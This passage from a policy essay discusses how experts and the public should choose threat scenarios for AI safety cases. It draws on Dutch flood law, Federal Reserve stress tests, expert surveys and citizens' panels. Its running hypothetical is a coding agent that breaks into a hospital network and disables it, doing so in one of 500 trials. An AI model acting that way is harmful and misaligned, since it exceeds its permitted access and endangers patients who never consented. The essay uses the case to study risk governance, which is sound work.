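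The researchers also asked an AI model to play five different experts. Its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of total risk was also much lower. A company that used such a model to save time might therefore drop scenarios that human experts would keep. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree.

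### When can experts rule a scenario out?

Experts who rule out a scenario are most convincing when they can point to an obstacle that doesn't depend on how good AI becomes. A chatbot can't supply enriched uranium, so physicists can be fairly confident that an amateur won't build a nuclear bomb in a garage, though they would still need to consider someone who steals the uranium. The argument that no model can do something yet is much weaker, because the forecasts behind it have been wrong by years. A company that relies on that argument should say which test result would put the scenario back in the safety case.

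A scenario shouldn't come off the list just because most of a panel finds it unlikely. If one qualified person describes a specific route to serious harm, someone with different training should look into it, and the company should record what they find. This would make the list longer, since an imaginative expert can always think of another route. But a first look might take two specialists a week, and most ideas would probably need no further study.

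If the specialists conclude that the route would work but that blocking it costs too much, they can report the cost of the precaution and how much risk it would remove. But their training doesn't give them a better claim than anyone else to decide whether the precaution is worth the money.

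## What say should the public have?

The people who pay for a precaution, or who live with the danger if it isn't taken, are mostly not the experts who assess it, so arguments about public involvement are often about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it because of who made it and how, even if they would have chosen differently. For example, residents who oppose a chemical plant might accept it after losing a fair vote, but not if the owner simply started building.

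### People who bear the risk

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the worst dangers of AI are "risks to all of us", so private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. When the imaginary coding agent disables a hospital, it harms patients who never bought it or agreed to its terms of service. An AI company can't ask for consent from everyone its model might harm, as a surgeon can with each patient, so the nearest substitute is to give the public a collective say.

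This argument applies beyond most governments' borders. Patients in Kenya can't vote for the California legislators who define catastrophic risk, even though an agent that threatens Californians could also reach their hospital.

A common objection to letting the public decide is that people fear vivid harms more than likely ones. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Other studies found that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. If the public chose the threat scenarios, companies might have to spend their testing budgets on whatever threats were in the news.

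But Slovic and his colleagues also found that people's estimates of yearly deaths were closer to the experts' than their risk rankings were. The rankings also reflected whether a hazard could kill many people at once and whether anyone could control it. These are reasonable concerns, and the Dutch rule that very deadly nuclear accidents must be disproportionately rare reflects a similar one. But overestimating tornado deaths is a mistake, and officials can correct such mistakes by giving people the figures before asking what they want. That works less well for AI, because experts often disagree about the figures by a factor of a hundred or more.

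### Accountability and delay

Voters can remove ministers who choose the wrong level of protection, but not a company's safety committee or a panel of virologists, and they may not even know who is on it.

Accountability takes time, though. A regulator as slow as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was with its design basis threat would finish after the AI model was obsolete. One reply, similar to Andrew Freedman's, is that legislators can set general rules and leave technical staff to apply them to each new model. A regulator could also add an urgent scenario immediately and consult people afterwards. Removing a scenario that way would be more dangerous, because people might be hurt before anyone could object.

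Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend that AI companies create bodies like the one they sit on, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. This would be faster than legislation. Each body would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, and would publish reasons for each decision. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and that Meta has adopted, in whole or in part, about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The 75% is the board's own count, and it doesn't show how important the rejected recommendations were.

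Such a board could hold a company to its own published list of threat scenarios. But voters don't choose its members, so it offers independence and openness more than democratic control. Yoshino and Lemos point out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't even open, since its governing agreement isn't public.

### What outsiders notice

In the 1970s and 1980s, British farm workers campaigned against a weedkiller called 2,4,5-T, which could contain dioxin. The sociologist Alan Irwin recounts the dispute in *Citizen Science* (1995). The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides concluded that the weedkiller was safe if people used it as recommended. The workers replied that people often couldn't, because instructions went missing and employers didn't always supply protective clothing.

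The committee had assumed that users would be well equipped, much as an AI developer might assume that customers keep to the terms of service. The workers could see that this assumption was wrong without knowing any toxicology. They had described a scenario that the committee should have assessed, even though they hadn't shown that the weedkiller was poisoning them.

The public probably has most to contribute on how people will use a model and what happens to those it harms. A nurse, for example, knows what happens on a ward when the computers fail, and which paper records no longer exist. Some experts in a survey by Schuett and colleagues, described below, cautioned that the public often lacks the knowledge to give meaningful input. That is true of some questions. Few people can judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone assemble a virus.

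*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that consultation can widen a list of risks. The team says its first draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. It added harms such as large-scale discrimination after a workshop and written comments, though a draft of the EU Code of Practice also influenced the change. The participants came from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups, so the consultation reached a wider circle of specialists rather than the general public.

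### Combining analysis with deliberation

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a way to combine expert and public contributions. Usually, scientists finish their analysis and someone then summarises it for officials and the public. The committee objected to this order because a clearer summary doesn't help if the scientists have studied the wrong question.

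The committee called its alternative an "analytic-deliberative" process. Analysis means answering factual questions by methods that other experts can check. Deliberation means that people discuss an issue, question one another and reconsider their views. The two alternate throughout:

1. Officials and affected people work out what the problem is and which harms matter.
2. They agree who will take part, when and how.
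3. They choose which options and outcomes to study.
4. Analysts collect and interpret the evidence, and participants can send them back with new questions.
5. The participants produce a summary that includes the remaining uncertainty and disagreement.

The responsible official then decides. The public's influence comes mainly from shaping what the analysts study.

For the coding agent, the company would hold a meeting before testing began. A hospital administrator might ask what happens if the agent breaks into a network like her hospital's. When engineers reported one break-in in 500 trials, she might ask whether the agent still breaks in when its instructions are clear, and they would run more trials. The final summary would list the group's remaining disagreements, such as who should pay for the monitoring.

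The committee distinguished "getting the science right" from "getting the right science". The company with the coding agent did only the first, because it never studied the hospital.

The process is expensive, and the committee accepted that a routine decision needs much less of it than a new and disputed one. It also includes no rule for what officials should do when people still disagree at the end. In 2008, another National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation tends to improve the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well, and can make matters worse when they do it badly. Inviting the public after a company has fixed a release date would probably count as doing it badly.

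### Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands has put much of this into law. After a storm flood killed 1,836 people there in 1953, the government required the sea defences of its most populous region to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The rule specified the event the engineers had to plan for, but not how much risk would remain for any one person.

Since 2017, the law has started from the person. By 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers work backwards from that limit. In simplified form,

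highest tolerable flood chance = 0.00001 ÷ (d × (1 − e)),

where d is the share of people in the flooded area who would die if they stayed, and e is the share who would get out in time. If 1% would die and nobody could leave, the highest tolerable chance is 1 in 1,000 a year. In a deep area where 5% would die, it is 1 in 5,000. If half the people in the first area could get out, it would be 1 in 500.

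The government then tightens the standard where a flood would do enough economic damage to justify stronger defences, or could kill many people at once. The resulting standards mostly range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers use them to calculate the water levels and waves that each stretch must withstand.

The individual limit also protects people whom a majority might otherwise sacrifice. A cost-benefit analysis alone could leave a small village with weak defences because there is little there to damage, but the limit applies to the village as well.

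Engineers could not have derived the flood limit of 1 in 100,000 from hydrology. The Dutch limit for people living near chemical plants is 1 in a million, ten times stricter, although both limits concern the risk of death. But flood defences for a low-lying country are expensive, and people may accept less risk from a company that profits from it than from the sea. Parliament is a suitable place to make such a choice.

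Dutch engineers also partly allow for missing scenarios. They divide the tolerable chance of flooding among the ways a dike can fail, such as waves washing over the top or water tunnelling underneath, and the standard division for dikes keeps 30% for other causes. With a standard of 1 in 10,000, the causes they assess individually may therefore add up to only 7 in 100,000. An AI regulator could likewise require the listed scenarios to stay well below the total limit. The reserve wouldn't have been enough for the coding agent's safety case, since the missing scenario alone was five times over the limit, but it would cover smaller omissions.

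The Dutch method depends on estimating how likely floods are, which is difficult even for floods because nobody has 100,000 years of records. An attacker, unlike a flood, would also look for the weakest dike. AI regulators can copy the order of the decisions, setting the tolerable risk first and then choosing the scenarios, more easily than the calculation.

### Opening the bank stress test

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began testing whether large banks could survive an imaginary recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. In the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The regulator writes the scenario that the company has to withstand, as with the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

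Until recently the Fed kept many of the equations in its stress-test models secret. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, reports that banks complained for years that the tests were subjective and onerous, and that the industry sued in 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite public comment on them and on the scenarios. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the programme had lacked transparency and a meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which belongs to one of the groups that sued. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected the changes to improve accountability, the models and confidence in the test's fairness.

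Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, warned that banks would game the test (Barr, 2025). Suppose the published model projects a 4% loss on a certain kind of loan in a recession, but a bank knows that the real figure is 15%. The bank could move $10 billion into those loans from others that would lose 10% both in the model and in reality. The projected loss would fall from $1 billion to $400 million, while the real loss would rise to $1.5 billion. Barr also feared that banks would neglect dangers outside the published scenarios, and that several might crowd into the same assets.

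He also predicted a "one-way ratchet", because banks would object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about assumptions that lower them. This could bias the test even if every comment were correct. If five of the Fed's assumptions overstate losses by $1 billion each and five understate them by the same amount, the errors cancel. If banks then point out only the five overstatements and the Fed corrects them, the test understates losses by $5 billion.

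The worry about capture by organised groups is clearest in public comment on stress tests. Anyone may comment, but a bank has economists to read hundreds of equations and a depositor doesn't. The Fed could partly correct this by paying someone to look for assumptions that are too mild. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, since the nuclear industry saw a secret draft that people living near the plants couldn't read.

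Barr's argument about the size of the capital requirements is harder to settle. He calculated that new models for three kinds of risk would have made banks' capital look about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, changes to the model of bank revenues would largely offset this, but Barr doubted the offset would last because that model relies on the banks' own estimates.

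The first scenarios opened for public comment changed little. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) called the final versions "substantially similar" to the proposed ones. It made two revisions to the part that simulates a market shock, partly to make it more plausible. The small changes are some evidence that public comment does not quickly make scenarios milder, but one year is too short to detect a gradual effect, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier tests.

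The Board finalized the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments on the scenarios every year, and on any important change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and only the more damaging one will count (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). That should make gaming the test a little harder, because a bank that protects itself against one shock may be exposed to the other. The Fed expects no significant change in total capital requirements. Barr dissented again, saying the new rules would significantly weaken the test.

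From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the reforms together to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. But when a new scenario exposes a real weakness, averaging delays the full increase in the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's projected losses rise from 3% to 5% of its assets, the average rises only to 4% in the first year.

The banking groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The reform therefore satisfied the organisations that had complained, but that is little evidence that it satisfied the public, which would bear much of the cost of another banking crisis.

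AI regulators could publish more than the Fed once did without copying everything it does now. Developers and the public both need to know that a model must not help a novice make a known pathogen. Neither needs the exact test questions in advance, and a developer that had them could train its model to do well on those questions alone.

### What experts think about public input

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements about AI thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part.

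| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| Civil society should give input | 1.28 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
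| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies. They objected much less to governments setting them alone, and were neutral about governments setting outer bounds and companies filling in the rest, an arrangement similar to that in California and the European Union. They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people.

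The experts rated the public lowest of the six groups that might give input, though the average rating was still positive. They rated academic institutions highest, and academics were the largest group of participants, at about 26%. The experts may be right about who has most to offer, but they had a stake in the answer. They agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set.

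Only 126 to 128 people, about a third of those invited, answered the questions about who should set thresholds. Most of the invitations went to a network of advisers to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 61% of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. They acknowledge that some statements were ambiguous and that they didn't ask participants whether thresholds are a good idea. The survey was also about thresholds in general, and someone could want a panel to set a risk limit but leave the list of threat scenarios to specialists.

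In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which measures would effectively reduce four kinds of AI risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% thought outside audits before release would work, and 51% to 78% thought the same of having a third party set limits that halt development or release when a model crosses them. The second measure combines a third party with an automatic halt, so some experts may have liked only one of the two.

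Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, so their answers are conditional on both. Only about 8% of the participants, or six people, worked in industry. A third party could be an auditing firm unknown to the public, so support for third parties isn't support for public control.

### Asking the public

Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to anyone. It attracted 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. An open invitation tends to reach people who already follow the subject, so it is a poor way to learn what the public wants, though a reasonable way to collect ideas.

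A representative poll does the second job better. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. This is good evidence that people want public authorities to have power over AI. But it doesn't show whether a safety case should cover a trained terrorist group or only a novice, and few people could give a considered answer to that on the spot.

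Citizens' panels give people time to learn. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting for age, sex and education. Members hear from experts who disagree, then discuss what they heard and write recommendations. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations for the European Union. The panel dealt with AI policy broadly and didn't choose threat scenarios for a safety case.

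Choosing panel members by lottery makes it harder for a company to capture the panel, since it can't arrange for its employees to be picked. But the organisers still choose the experts and the questions, and a small panel can leave out whole groups. If organisers drew 60 names purely at random, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about a 30% chance of having no member on the panel (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). One such group might be people who depend on home medical equipment, who are particularly affected by power cuts.

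A panel would probably be most useful for general questions that come up in every safety case. For example, it could consider whether 1,000 deaths spread over a year should count as much as 1,000 deaths in a day. People can have a reasoned opinion about that without understanding how a model works. OpenAI's criteria exclude some of these slow harms.

### When the details are secret

Any public process is harder to run when a threat scenario contains information that could help an attacker, but often only part of the scenario is dangerous to publish. A regulator could say, without naming a weapon, that it left out attacks by foreign governments because it considers them the army's job. Readers could then dispute whether the army should be responsible for them. The British government does something similar when it publishes a National Risk Register based on a classified assessment.

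The weakness of this approach is that readers can't check whether the hidden details support the published reasons. Sometimes the reason is sensitive too. If a regulator announced that it had left out attacks by boat because guards couldn't stop one, it would be telling attackers that such an attack could succeed.

It can also be hard to get withheld details to the people who need them. In 2011, two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the methods. But officials had no workable system for sending the methods to scientists watching for similar mutations in wild birds. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by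 12 votes to 6.

A panel whose members have security clearances can read everything, so it could check whether the published reasons match the secret ones. It could also publish how its members voted, as the biosecurity board did. From a divided vote, the public would learn that there was a serious dispute without learning what it was about. However, the government decides who gets a clearance, and people who spend years inside a secret system may come to share its assumptions.

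One member of such a panel could have the job of arguing for the public. British courts already use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, when the government relies on secret evidence. The advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but usually can't discuss the case with that person afterwards without permission. An advocate for hospital patients or people living near a nuclear plant would face the same restriction. The plant's advocate, for example, could object to removing a weapon from the list but couldn't ask residents how much they would pay to be safe from it.

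Legislators have more power than a panel because they can summon officials, withhold money and change the law. Voters can also remove them. But legislators have many other duties, and few have the training to notice a missing scenario without expert staff. Even a committee with access to secrets may not control what it publishes. In October 2019, the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference. The public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election.

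Barr objected to publishing the Fed's models because nobody could take them back if disclosure turned out to be a mistake. A regulator can release a secret later, so it has some reason to start by withholding it. But officials who can keep a secret indefinitely have little reason to reconsider it. A fixed review date would help. The details would become public on that date unless the regulator persuaded a security-cleared panel that they were still dangerous. Test questions for an AI model might be safe to publish once the regulator has replaced them, but instructions for making a pathogen more contagious might never be safe to publish.
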